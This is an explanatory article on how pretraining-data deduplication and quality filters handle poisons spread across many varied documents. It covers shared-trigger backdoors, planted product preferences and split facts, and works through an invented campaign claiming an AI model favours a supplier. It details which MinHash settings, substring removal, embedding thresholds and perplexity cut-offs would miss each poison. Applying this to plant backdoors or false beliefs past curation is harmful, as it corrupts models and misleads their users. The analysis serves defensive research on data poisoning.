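# How deduplication and quality filtering of pretraining data treat poisons written as many varied documents

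## What does it mean to spread a poison across many documents, and what happens to web text before training?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web, to improve its predictions. Post-training then uses far less material to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. The text used for pretraining is called the pretraining corpus, and the fixed sequence of steps that turns crawled pages into that corpus is called the curation pipeline.

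Anyone can put up a web page, so anyone can try to get text into a future model's training data. Researchers call such text poison when somebody plants it to change how the trained model behaves, for instance to make it recommend a product or break down whenever a certain phrase appears.

Developers can't guard against this by reading all their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on an open model, describes a pretraining corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 3.87 billion documents. Spending one minute on each document, without a break, would take one person more than 7,000 years. A newer corpus, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has 23.8 trillion tokens, about four times as many.

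Software can search a corpus that size, but only for things somebody has thought to look for. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools to count and search strings across ten well-known corpora, and found much that nobody had documented. About half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates, and a run of ten question marks appeared some 9 million times in C4. A planted phrase that occurred 300 times in C4 would rank very low on any list of common strings, and nobody would search for it without already suspecting it.

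### One message, planted four ways

In an invented example, M is an AI model that companies consult about purchasing, and S is a supplier. Someone wants future language models to learn the claim that M favours S, and they have 300 documents to plant.

The crudest plan, repeated-copy poison, is to write one paragraph making the claim and post it 300 times, perhaps with a different headline on some copies.

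Shared-trigger poison also repeats something, but only a small part of each document. The 300 texts may be about gardening, football or tax, but each contains the same odd string of characters followed by the statement that M favours S. The planter hopes the trained model will make the statement when a user's question contains the string and behave normally otherwise, which makes the change hard to notice. Security researchers call this a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora that contained a few hundred such documents. Each document began with different ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a passage of gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the corpus contained 250 of these documents, but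 not when it contained 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Same-claim poison needs no trigger. The 300 texts might include a trade columnist's complaint, a forum answer and a buyer's account of a disappointing tender, each in its own words and each stating or implying that M favours S. Anyone who later asks a model trained on them about M and S might get the planted answer. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) calls this belief manipulation and reports that it consistently tilted models towards the planted side in comparisons of both facts and products. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues took three pairs of rivals, including Boeing and Airbus, and wrote a small set of short questions and answers that always preferred the same side but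 gave a different reason each time, such as safety, cost or comfort.

In split-fact poison, no text states the claim, and each of the 300 texts describes a single order. For example, a bakery asked M where to buy flour sacks and then bought them from S, and a clinic asked about gloves and bought them from S. A single order doesn't show that M favours S, since the bakery had to buy its sacks somewhere, but 300 orders that almost all went to S imply that it does.

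There is some evidence that a language model could add up the orders. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 on documents that each gave the distance from an unidentified place, "City 50337", to some known city. The model could then say that the place was Paris and name a food people eat there. In another test, closer to the bakery and the clinic, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. The researchers call the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models, and they tested it under favourable conditions, training a finished model further on one narrow task with about 5,000 examples for each city. In pretraining, the 300 orders would be scattered among billions of documents about other things.

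Same-claim and split-fact poison are both distributed poison, meaning that their content is spread across many varied documents. The boundary between distributed and repeated-copy poison is not always clear. If someone posts one paragraph many times and changes a few words each time, the postings are near-duplicates (documents whose wording overlaps above a set threshold). If they change most of the words, the postings are different documents with the same claim. The people who build the pipeline choose the near-duplicate threshold, so their choice partly determines which kind of poison a text is.

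### From crawl to corpus

Commercial developers mostly keep their pipelines private. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe curation strategies as "closely guarded trade secrets", and *OLMo* (2024) reports that even developers who release a model often don't release its pretraining data. Reflection does describe how it curated the data for Beam, whose parameters it has released. The fullest public account with counts at each step is still the one for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the Allen Institute's model, and it is a good guide to the order of the steps. Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face built FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, using much the same sequence.

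Collecting web text starts with a crawl, in which a program fetches one web address after another. The Dolma 3 team used 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that has been running since 2007. Together they contained 252.6 billion documents, many of them the same pages fetched again in later snapshots.

Text extraction then takes each page separately, removes the HTML code, menus and other boilerplate, and keeps the text a person would read. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on text from a careful extractor did clearly better than models trained on Common Crawl's own plain-text version of the same pages.

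The next steps are language identification and rule-based filtering. A small classifier guesses the language of each page, and the English-only pipelines drop pages it doesn't label as English. The rules are mostly about form. They discard pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that are too short or too long, pages with too many symbols, and pages that repeat themselves or contain stock spam phrases. One FineWeb rule removes a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, and another removes it if at least two-thirds of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The Dolma 3 team ran the language check after most of the rules, while the FineWeb team ran it early and added more rules after deduplication. Each of these tests looks at a single page or its address, and none checks whether the page is true. In Dolma 3, the language check and rules together cut the pool by 84.6%, to 38.8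 billion documents.

Deduplication is where the pipeline starts to compare documents with each other. The Dolma 3 team did it in three passes:

- Removing exact copies took out two-thirds of the pool and left 12.8 billion documents.
- Removing near-duplicates, which the software finds by estimating how much wording two documents share, left 9.8 billion.
- The last pass looked for any passage of 500 bytes or more that recurred within a large slice of the corpus, and deleted the repeats while keeping at least one occurrence. It removed 14% of the remaining text but very few whole documents, leaving 9.7 billion.

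The first two passes compare pairs of documents, and the third compares pairs of passages. All three match text by its wording.

A quality classifier, a small trained model, scores each page on its own by how closely it resembles text that the engineers picked out as good. The Dolma 3 team also sorted every page into one of 24 topics, ranked the pages within each topic by score, and cut each ranking into 20 bands, which gave 480 subsets. A page's band therefore depends on how the other pages on its topic scored.

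Engineers handle text in bulk only at the weighting step, when they decide how often the model will see each source, topic and quality band. For Dolma 3, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured which mixture did best on a set of benchmark tasks, and favoured the higher quality bands within each topic. A page from the best band could appear up to seven times in the final mix, while pages from the worst bands did not appear at all. About 3.15 billion web documents remained, roughly one in eighty of those in the original crawl.

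Some developers have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose or exercises. The Allen Institute team left this step out of the main pretraining run and used it in a short later stage they call midtraining, where, for example, a model turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. The rewriting model works on one page or passage at a time.

### The set that no step examines

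Nearly every step in that sequence processes one document or one pair of documents at a time. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the Allen Institute's corpus, makes a similar division. It uses "filtering" for operations on a document or part of one, and "mixing" for operations across files, which consist of removing duplicates, removing test questions, and sampling some material more or less often.

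A distributed poison exists only as a set of documents. The trade columnist's grumble about M and S, for example, is in English, is a normal length, has sentences that end in full stops, shares little wording with any other page, and probably scores about as well as other trade columns. These results are all correct, but the column is poison because somebody planted it along with 299 others to the same end, and no step in the pipeline examines the 300 together. The split-fact version is even harder to catch, because a patient human reviewer who read only the page about the bakery's flour sacks would have no reason to object to it.

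Comparing two documents could in principle reveal either of the other two kinds of poison. With repeated copies, any two are enough to show the repetition. Documents with a shared trigger all contain the same string, but it may be short relative to the rest of the text, so a test that measures overlap between whole documents may well miss it.

Weighting does deal with thousands or millions of documents together, but engineers adjust it by benchmark scores, and a benchmark on mathematics or reading comprehension doesn't measure how many pages agree about a supplier. Graf and colleagues make the related point that designers built the quality filters to remove poor or unnatural language, document by document, and did not have adversaries in mind.

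A step that flags agreement across pages would also flag well-known facts, which different people state in different words across the web. It would have to distinguish a coordinated campaign from a real consensus. This is why nobody is known to have added such a step, though some commercial laboratory may run one that outsiders have no way to know about.

A distributed poison does not necessarily get through easily. A page with no close copy, like the columnist's complaint, avoids removal by deduplication, but it still has to pass the rules and then the weighting, which in Dolma 3 left out about two-thirds of the web documents that had passed every earlier step. Most ordinary pages don't reach a corpus, and planted pages that look ordinary will probably be removed at a similar rate.

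### Getting into the corpus and changing the model

The 300 documents can do harm only if some of them reach the corpus (survival) and a model trained on those behaves differently as a result (learning). The survival rate is the share of documents of a given kind that a pipeline keeps, and it doesn't measure learning. If 120 of the 300 columns get through, the survival rate is 40%.

Whether a poison survives deduplication is a separate question from whether a model would learn its claim. Deduplication might reduce 300 identical copies to one, even though the model might have learned the claim very efficiently if all the copies had stayed in. Nearly all of the 300 purchase reports might survive, but the model might learn nothing from them because it never puts them together.

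Souly and colleagues put their poison directly into the training data, without filtering. Their figure of 250 is therefore the number of documents that must reach the training data, and someone who published 250 pages on the web could not rely on all of them getting there. According to Graf and colleagues, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* also assumed direct access to the training data.

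Graf and colleagues study whether poison gets into a corpus separately from whether it has any effect. They calculate the chance that one attempt ends up in the corpus by multiplying the probabilities that an outsider can place text on a page, that the crawl and text extraction then capture it, and that the filters then keep it. To measure the effect, they mix known amounts of poison into a corpus, train models on it, and test the models before and after post-training.

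The two measurements also have different weaknesses. Estimating survival takes no model training, since a researcher can run sample pages through published filters, but the result applies to those filters, and a commercial pipeline may behave differently. Measuring learning means pretraining a model from scratch for each dose and kind of poison, which is expensive enough to keep the models small. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters in Graf and colleagues' work and 13 billion in Souly and colleagues' work, while Beam has about 500 billion, of which about 23 billion are active at a time.

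## Does removing near-duplicates catch poisons that are worded differently?

Deduplication removes several kinds of repeated text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper on a public test bed for comparing curation methods, lists three: identical pages, pages that differ only in a header or footer, and pages that have plenty of text of their own but share a block of boilerplate. All three are defined by wording, so two columns that accuse M of favouring S in quite different words are not duplicates. Deduplication should therefore mostly leave same-claim and split-fact poison alone, though it would remove some distributed poison and miss some that one might expect it to catch.

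### Exact copies and near-copies

Exact hashing takes the least computation of any deduplication method. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always produce the same number, and texts that differ by a single comma almost certainly produce different ones. The software computes a number for each page and keeps one page for each distinct number. *Olmo 3* ran this step first only to save computing time, since the slower near-duplicate pass would have found the identical pages too.

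Exact hashing would cut 300 pasted copies of one paragraph down to one. It misses copies that differ at all, and copies on the web often do. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found the same story twice in a collection of news sentences, identical except that one copy began with a town's name and the other with a news agency's initials.

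To check whether two pages are near-duplicates, engineers cut each one into overlapping runs, usually of five words. A 200-word article has 196 such runs, since one begins at every word except the last four. The Jaccard similarity of two pages is the number of runs they share divided by the number of runs found in either.

Suppose someone posts a 200-word article about M and S twice, each time under a different ten-word headline. Both postings contain the article's 196 five-word runs, and each has ten more that include a word from its own headline. They share 196 runs out of 216, a similarity of 0.91. Now suppose someone makes the same claim in a new 200-word article that shares only a quoted 24-word sentence with the first. The two articles share 20 runs out of 372, a similarity of 0.05. Without the quotation, the similarity would be close to zero.

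Computing this for every pair is infeasible. After exact deduplication, the Dolma 3 pool still held 12.7 billion documents, or about 80 billion billion pairs. MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder published in 1997, avoids this problem by using fingerprints.

MinHash applies the same hash function to every five-word run on two pages and keeps only the lowest number from each page. A good hash function scatters its numbers as if at random, so every run found on either page is equally likely to get the lowest number of all. The two pages' lowest numbers match if that run is on both pages and differ otherwise, so the chance of a match is the Jaccard similarity. A single comparison gives little information, so MinHash repeats the process with a hundred or several thousand different hash functions and keeps each page's lowest numbers as its fingerprint. The share of positions at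 which two fingerprints agree is a good estimate of the similarity.

Comparing fingerprints pair by pair would still take too long, so engineers cut each fingerprint into b bands of r numbers. Two pages become a candidate pair if all r numbers agree in at least one band, and the software can find such pairs by sorting, without comparing everything with everything. For a pair with similarity s, any one band agrees with probability sʳ. All b bands fail to agree with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. So the method catches the pair with probability

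1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 numbers, or 9,000 numbers per document. (In their paper, b is the 20 and r is the 450, the reverse of the usage here.) For two documents with a similarity of 0.8, each band has about a 1 in 87 chance of matching, and the chance that at least one of the 450 matches is 99.5%. That chance falls to 30% at a similarity of 0.7 and to 0.04% at 0.5.

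Other teams choose differently. Penedo and colleagues used 14 bands of 8 for FineWeb, aiming at pages at least 75% similar. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), about a language model for manufacturing text, reports 20 bands of 20. Putting these settings into the formula gives the chance that each one catches a pair:

| Similarity of the pair | Lee and colleagues, 450 × 20 | Penedo and colleagues, 14 × 8 | *ManufactuBERT*, 20 × 20 |
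|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 (same article, new headline) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 92% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 56% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 5% | 0.002% |
| 0.05 (same claim, reworded) | practically zero | less than one in a billion | practically zero |

The settings differ a lot on partly rewritten copies, which would fall in the middle of the range. All of them nearly always catch the article with the new headline, and none has any real chance of catching the one written from scratch.

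An engineer could loosen the setting to 14 bands of a single number each, which would catch a pair at 0.05 about half the time. But two unrelated pages can also reach 0.05 if both carry the same cookie notice or licence, which is common. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that after near-duplicate documents were removed across a whole corpus, lines that occurred only once made up just 54% of the remaining text. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports a related problem with SimHash, another fingerprint method, which wrongly flagged long documents as near-duplicates of each other. The team stopped relying on it for documents over 6,000 characters.

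### Checking the candidates

A matching band only suggests that two pages are alike, so Lee and colleagues then compute the pair's actual Jaccard similarity and rule out the pair as duplicates unless it exceeds 0.8. For the remaining pairs, they compute the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. The edit similarity is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text, and it must also exceed 0.8. The article with the new headline needs at most ten replacements in 210 words, so its edit similarity is at least 0.95 and it counts as a duplicate.

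Reflection built Beam's deduplication the same way, with MinHash as a fast first pass and edit distance over tokens as the check. When two documents match, the software removes the one that ranks lower by source or quality, using a fixed tie-break if neither decides. Reflection accepts some wrong deletions, and in some cases it skips the edit-distance check for very long documents and very repetitive groups. *Olmo 3* instead recomputed Jaccard similarity exactly, on runs of three tokens.

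This kind of check can only remove pairs from the list, so it doesn't help with the pairs in the reworded column, which were never on it. Some pipelines have no such check. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, lists four stages in Datatrove, the tool released with FineWeb: computing the fingerprints, finding matching bands, joining the matches into clusters, and keeping one page per cluster. Without a check, about one in twenty pairs with a similarity of only 0.5 would count as duplicates under FineWeb's setting.

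When deduplication joins matches into clusters, pages A and C end up in the same cluster if both match page B, even if A and C have much less in common. This could reduce a set of planted texts to a single page if each text matches the next, even though the more distant ones would not match directly.

Poisons meant to be varied can also become repeated copies if they are written from a template. Lee and colleagues found that much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was machine-generated, with pages identical except for the names of places, businesses and products. One pair of pages advertised the same airline's flights on two different routes. Another pair advertised two hospitals in different towns for different procedures, and had an edit similarity of almost exactly 0.8, the cut-off. If the 300 reports of purchases from S all followed one form, with only the customer, the goods and the date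 changed, near-duplicate removal could well reduce them to a handful, and it would do the same to 300 honest reports from a real procurement system.

### How many copies stay behind

Deduplication leaves one copy of a text only among the pages that the software compares with each other. *Olmo 3* split the 12.7 billion documents left after exact hashing into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each part separately. If someone planted 300 slightly altered copies of a paragraph and they fell evenly across the parts, up to 32 would remain.

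Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each Common Crawl snapshot separately. They had tried comparing pages across all 96 snapshots, but this improved the trained model only modestly, and several lighter versions of the global comparison did no better than the separate runs. A page that stays online for years can therefore appear in FineWeb many times. When Wang and colleagues ran one global MinHash pass over FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, it shrank from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. The removed text probably came mainly from pages that several snapshots had captured. Both the trade columnist's complaint and a pasted advertisement could be repeated this way.

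Deleted copies can also still affect training. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, a later step gives each surviving document a weight that grows with the size of the cluster it came from, on the reasoning that people copy popular content. The weights stop growing for very large clusters, which tend to be spam or boilerplate, and trainers may ignore the weights. A trainer who used them would show the model a planted paragraph more often if it originally had many copies.

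### Passages that repeat inside different pages

Someone might paste the same 80-word pitch for S into 300 pages that are otherwise about different things. If each page is 800 words long, any two share 76 of their combined 1,516 five-word sequences. Their similarity is 0.05, no higher than that of the two independent articles. Comparing whole pages can therefore miss a short repeated passage, so engineers use other methods to find it.

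Lee and colleagues join the entire corpus into one string and sort every position in it by the text that begins there, which produces a suffix array. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The fragment "ana" occurs twice in the word, so two neighbouring entries, ana and anana, begin with it. Any long passage that occurs more than once in the corpus also begins neighbouring entries, so the software can find every such repeat by reading down the list once.

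The result then depends on how long a passage must be to count as a repeat. Matches of fewer than ten tokens are common in any text. Lee and colleagues inspected matches of 25 tokens by hand, found no false positives, and set the minimum at 50 to be safe. In C4, 7.18% of all tokens were part of such repeats. One 61-word sentence, apparently about wedding decorations, occurred 61,036 times. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a drop-down menu of month names that occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl and that only exact substring matching could identify.

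*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) tried cutting repeated passages out, leaving them in place but not training on them, and dropping the whole page when repeats made up too much of it. Either of the first two methods would keep the 80-word pitch out of training, at least in pages that the software compares with each other, while keeping the rest of each page. A trigger string followed by one short sentence about M and S would be missed because it is well under the 50-token limit. Lowering the limit enough to catch it would also delete ordinary phrases everywhere.

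Wang and colleagues, who work on Tencent's Hunyuan models, published a method in August 2026 that counts before it deletes. The software splits pages at line and sentence boundaries into chunks and replaces numbers with a placeholder, so that sentences differing only in a date or a price count as the same. It then hashes each chunk and counts its occurrences across the whole corpus, with no division into parts. A formula then sets how many copies to keep. For a chunk that occurs C times and is L characters long, the number is

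1 + (g − 1) × α, rounded up

where g = C(1 − 1/N)^(C−1) and α = 1 − L/512, or zero for chunks longer than 512 characters. The term g is the number of copies that would survive, on average, if one scattered the corpus at random over N parts and deleted the chunk wherever two or more copies met. The team set N to about 33.

With that setting, the software keeps 11 copies of a 100-character sentence that occurs 30 times, but only one copy if the sentence occurs 300 times. It keeps one copy of any passage longer than 512 characters, however often the passage occurs. The reasoning is that a short phrase found a few dozen times is probably a quotation or a common expression, while a long passage found thousands of times is probably a template. To avoid leaving holes in the text, the software deletes surplus chunks only where consecutive ones total at least 100 characters.

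This method would remove pasted pitches more thoroughly than a suffix array that covers one part of the corpus at a time. It would also catch purchase reports whose sentences are identical except for the dates, though changing the customer's name would be enough to make two chunks differ. It would miss a trigger inside sentences that otherwise differ, because it counts only whole sentences or lines. The rule about holes also tends to spare short sentences, whether planted or not. Developers have little reason to remove more. In the team's tests, a model trained on text that kept exactly one copy of each chunk averaged 52.1 over eight benchmarks, slightly below the 52.9 for the more lenient formula.

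### Comparing meaning instead of wording

Embedding methods compare texts by their content rather than by shared strings. A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Engineers compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated.

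The best-known such method is SemDeDup. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes how its inventors applied it to C4. They ran each document through a small language model and used its activations at the last token as the embedding. They grouped the embeddings into clusters of roughly similar documents and computed the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster. They didn't compare documents from different clusters, which saved a great deal of computing. Pairs above a preset threshold counted as duplicates.

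Some developers deduplicate using embeddings. The *ManufactuBERT* team ran SemDeDup after MinHash on manufacturing pages from FineWeb, and the two together removed about 80% of the documents. *SieveIVF* (2026) describes an embedding-based step in a Tencent pipeline for models that handle images as well as text. Reflection and the *Olmo 3* team describe only wording-based deduplication for their pretraining corpora.

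Whether SemDeDup would group the texts that accuse M of favouring S depends almost entirely on the similarity threshold. According to *CuraWeb* (2026), pipelines typically fix it at a value such as 0.95. Even a threshold that high can remove useful documents. *CuraWeb* found that a hard cut-off deleted valuable technical documents with similarities between 0.90 and 1.00, and replaced it with a scheme that removes a document only after it collects penalties from several close matches.

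Real rewordings can be much further apart. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched training data for reworded benchmark problems, a task close to finding texts that make the same claim. Across some 128,000 pairs, the likelihood that two texts were the same problem rose with cosine similarity, with the turning point between 0.5 and 0.6. The researchers call the measure useful but imperfect. Embedding models differ in scale, so these values can't be compared directly with a 0.95 threshold set for another model. Still, a threshold near 0.95 would probably miss most rewordings of a programming problem, and those are more alike than a columnist's complaint, a forum answer and a buyer's story making the same claim.

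Lowering the similarity threshold would group the planted texts as duplicates, but it would also group many legitimate texts. Suppose forty local papers report a flood in the same town, each with its own interviews and account of the damage. The reports share a subject, a date, names and vocabulary, so they are likely to be at least as similar to one another as the planted texts about M and S. A threshold low enough to merge the planted texts would then reduce the forty reports to one.

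Embeddings are also a poor guide to what a text claims, because they reflect subject matter, genre and style. An article that defends M against the accusation would use the same names and procurement jargon as the column, and its embedding might well be closer to the column's than that of the forum answer that agrees with the column. If the software treated the column and the rebuttal as duplicates and kept only one, nothing in the method would make it keep the honest one.

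Split-fact poison is even harder for deduplication to catch. A page about a bakery's flour sacks and a page about a clinic's gloves have little in common except M, S and the fact that each describes an order. An embedding model would probably place the first near other pages about baking and the second near other pages about health care. The two might fall into different clusters, in which case SemDeDup would never compare them.

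Comparing texts by meaning works better when engineers know what they are looking for. Reflection, for example, used embeddings to flag possible paraphrases of coding benchmark problems in its midtraining data, and a language model then reviewed them. Reflection could do this because it had the benchmark problems, but no one has a list of the claims that attackers may be trying to plant.

### Backdoor documents are not copies either

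The documents in the best-known experiments don't support the conclusion that deduplication protects against older attacks, where a trigger string recurs in every document, and fails only against newer attacks, where the documents vary.

In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from a randomly chosen public-domain document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary. Any two poisoned documents therefore had only the trigger in common.

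Any run of five words that contains the trigger also contains four neighbouring words, which differ from one poisoned document to the next, so the Jaccard similarity between two such documents is zero. MinHash would never select them as a candidate pair, whatever the number of bands, and the trigger is far too short for substring removal to catch. If the corpus also contains the original documents, removal with a suffix array might cut some of the openings, but the trigger and the gibberish would stay.

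The team trained 72 models, three per setup, on 6 to 260 billion tokens each. They measured how much the trigger's presence in the input raised the perplexity of a model's output, which is a measure of how surprising the text is. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or more poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

A second experiment, on a 6.9-billion-parameter model already halfway through its training, also used poisoned documents that weren't copies of one another. The researchers took ordinary documents, inserted a trigger of three Latin words at a random point in each, and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation, so that the model would learn to switch language.

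Neither Souly and colleagues nor *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* ran a filter on the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues name data filtering before training as one of the defences that future work should explore. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* predicts that perplexity filters would catch some of its gibberish documents, each of which contained a different random string. It predicts that the documents meant to change a model's beliefs would pass most filters, because they were in English and had none of the debris, such as leftover HTML, that filters look for. Graf and colleagues have since run poisoned pages through real filters.

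There is some reason to doubt the expectation about beliefs, at least for deduplication. The experiment used 40 training questions for each of 100 pairs of products or facts, or 4,000 in all. The poison made up 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or about 25,000 tokens per question. Each document was a short exchange of a question and an answer, so each question must have appeared many times. A near-duplicate filter might have removed a good part of the poison, depending on how much the answers varied. The experiment shows that models can absorb a planted preference from this material, but the effect may be partly due to repetition that a real pipeline would have reduced.

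What separates the poisons that deduplication removes from those it leaves, then, is how much wording their documents share, and a trigger adds almost nothing to that. Against the four kinds, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Repeated-copy | Shared-trigger | Same-claim | Split-fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hashing | Removes identical copies | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| MinHash, with or without a check | Removes most copies, but can leave one per part or snapshot | No effect if the surrounding text varies | No effect if the wording is independent | Removes reports that follow one template |
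| Long repeated passages | Cuts the repeated text | Cuts only a long fixed passage around the trigger | Cuts only long shared quotations | Cuts only long shared template text |
| Frequency-aware removal | Cuts long passages to about one copy | Cuts only whole sentences or lines that repeat | Almost no effect | Cuts sentences that differ only in numbers |
| Embeddings, at usual thresholds | Removes copies | Unknown | Removes only the closest rewordings | Probably no effect |

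The row for embeddings is the least certain. None of the teams that describe these methods tested them on poison, so the row rests on findings about benchmark problems and technical pages. The 250 documents that end in gibberish might have similar embeddings, and SemDeDup would then group them for a reason unrelated to the trigger.

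## How do perplexity and quality filters score a plausible false text?

The trade columnist's complaint about M and S survives deduplication, but it still has to pass filters that score each page separately. These filters use fixed rules about a page's form, perplexity, or classifiers that learn from examples. Engineers built them to remove spam, leftover menus and text that nobody wrote for a reader, and a well-written column with a false claim in it is none of these.

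### Rules about form

The best-known filtering rules come from Gopher, a language model DeepMind described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). The Gopher team judged most web text too poor to train on because software had generated much of it, some consisted of keywords for search engines, and social media posts often lacked context or substance. The team chose a few easily understood rules and discarded every page that broke any of them.

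| Rule | A page fails if | Typical page it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Length | it has fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words | Stubs, data dumps |
| Word length | its average word has fewer than 3 or more than 10 characters | Strings of codes |
| Letters | fewer than 80% of its words contain a letter | Tables of figures |
| Symbols | it has more than one hash sign, or more than one ellipsis, for every ten words | Lists of hashtags |
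| Lines | over 90% of its lines start with a bullet point, or over 30% end in an ellipsis | Menus, lists of cut-off headlines |
| Stop words | it lacks at least two of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* | Keyword lists, gibberish |
| Repetition | repeats make up too much of it, for example over 30% of its lines | Templates, spam |

The repetition rule sets thirteen limits, which get stricter as the repeated run gets longer. Repeated five-word runs may cover up to 15% of a page's characters, but repeated ten-word runs only 10%. The team had noticed that repetitive pages tend to contain little information, and they suspected that repetitive training text was part of why language models get stuck repeating themselves. All thirteen limits apply within one page, so a paragraph about M and S pasted 300 times on the same page would break them, but the same paragraph posted once on each of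 300 pages would not.

Developers still use these rules, though they are old for the field. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a newer web-filtering pipeline, keeps Gopher's limits and adds others, such as a maximum share of digits. Reflection computes many of the same quantities for Beam, including the share of a page's text inside repeated runs of five to ten words.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran several filters on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The repetition rule alone left 45.3% of the tokens, and the stop-word rule alone left 50.4%. The stop-word rule probably removed so much because most of the crawl is not in English, since a language filter alone left 28.2%. All the rules together, including the language filter, left 13%.

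In *AboutMe* (2024), a study of what filters do to websites whose owners describe themselves, the length and repetition rules removed the most pages, while the symbol rule affected only 0.135%. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mainly of machine-written text, loosened Dolma's version of the rules because footers and similar boilerplate caused it to discard many valid pages.

A 600-word trade column passes every rule in the table, as does nearly anything a person writes with ordinary care. The purchase reports in the split-fact version are more likely to be removed, since a two-sentence notice that a bakery bought flour sacks from S is too short. Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents would normally have the required two stop words in their ordinary openings. But the *FLUX* pipeline also requires stop words to make up at least 20% of a page, and a long run of random tokens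 would probably push a document below that.

According to *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual successor to FineWeb, stop words don't indicate that a text is good, but their absence helps identify text that isn't natural language. The other rules are similar, in that a page that fails one is quite likely to be junk, but a page that passes them all isn't necessarily good.

### Perplexity

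The rules count words and symbols but ignore whether the words form likely sentences. Perplexity measures this. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a page, given the tokens before it, and for a page of N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came i-th. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 40, the perplexity is 40. Predictable text scores low. The value depends on the model, so a 40 from one model and a 40 from another mean different things.

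Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, scored web pages in 48 languages by perplexity. For each language they trained a 5-gram model on Wikipedia, which estimates the probability of each token from the four before it, using counts of how often those sequences occur. Such a model is fast enough to run on billions of pages. Low perplexity therefore means that a page resembles Wikipedia over short stretches of text. They sorted the pages in each language by score into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail.

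Journalism and other careful writing ranked in the head. Lists of keywords scored badly, but so did valid text with a vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums. The ranking partly reflected usefulness. When the team trained word representations on each part of the English text, those from the head scored 77.9 on a test of word analogies, those from the middle 74.2 and those from the tail 62.0. The team still didn't delete any text because of its perplexity, since they thought some of the tail might be useful.

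Two invented documents show which poisons this score would expose. The first resembles those in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, with 100 tokens of ordinary prose at a perplexity of 40 followed by 600 random tokens. For the random part, 100,000 is a reasonable figure. Mohri and colleagues put the loss from guessing uniformly among all the tokens in their tokenizer's vocabulary at about 10.8 per token, which is a perplexity of about 50,000, and a model that expects English does worse than that on random tokens. The natural logarithm of 40 is 3.69 and that of 100,000 is 11.51, so the average is

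(100 × 3.69 + 600 × 11.51) / 700 ≈ 10.4

and the perplexity of the whole document is exp(10.4), or about 33,000. Ordinary prose scores nowhere near this, so even a very lenient cut-off would remove the document.

The second document has 500 tokens, of which 497 are fluent and three form a rare trigger string. Giving the trigger the same 100,000, the average is

(497 × 3.69 + 3 × 11.51) / 500 ≈ 3.74

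and the perplexity is about 42, compared with 40 for the same page without the trigger. A foreign surname, a part number or a typing error has the same effect, so no cut-off could separate this page from honest ones. Scoring shorter stretches would make the trigger stand out more. In a paragraph of 60 tokens the same three would raise the perplexity from 40 to about 59, but they would share that score with every paragraph that contains an unusual name.

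A false statement is harder still to detect, because each of its words may be quite likely. Mohri and colleagues give the example of a page stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of one half and "Copenhagen" one in 10,000. The wrong city adds about 8.5 to the page's total negative log-probability, or 0.017 per token on a 500-token page, which raises the perplexity from 40 to 40.7. The claim about M and S would not cause even this rise, because no model has learnt M's real favourite. A sentence that names S is therefore about as likely as one that names a rival.

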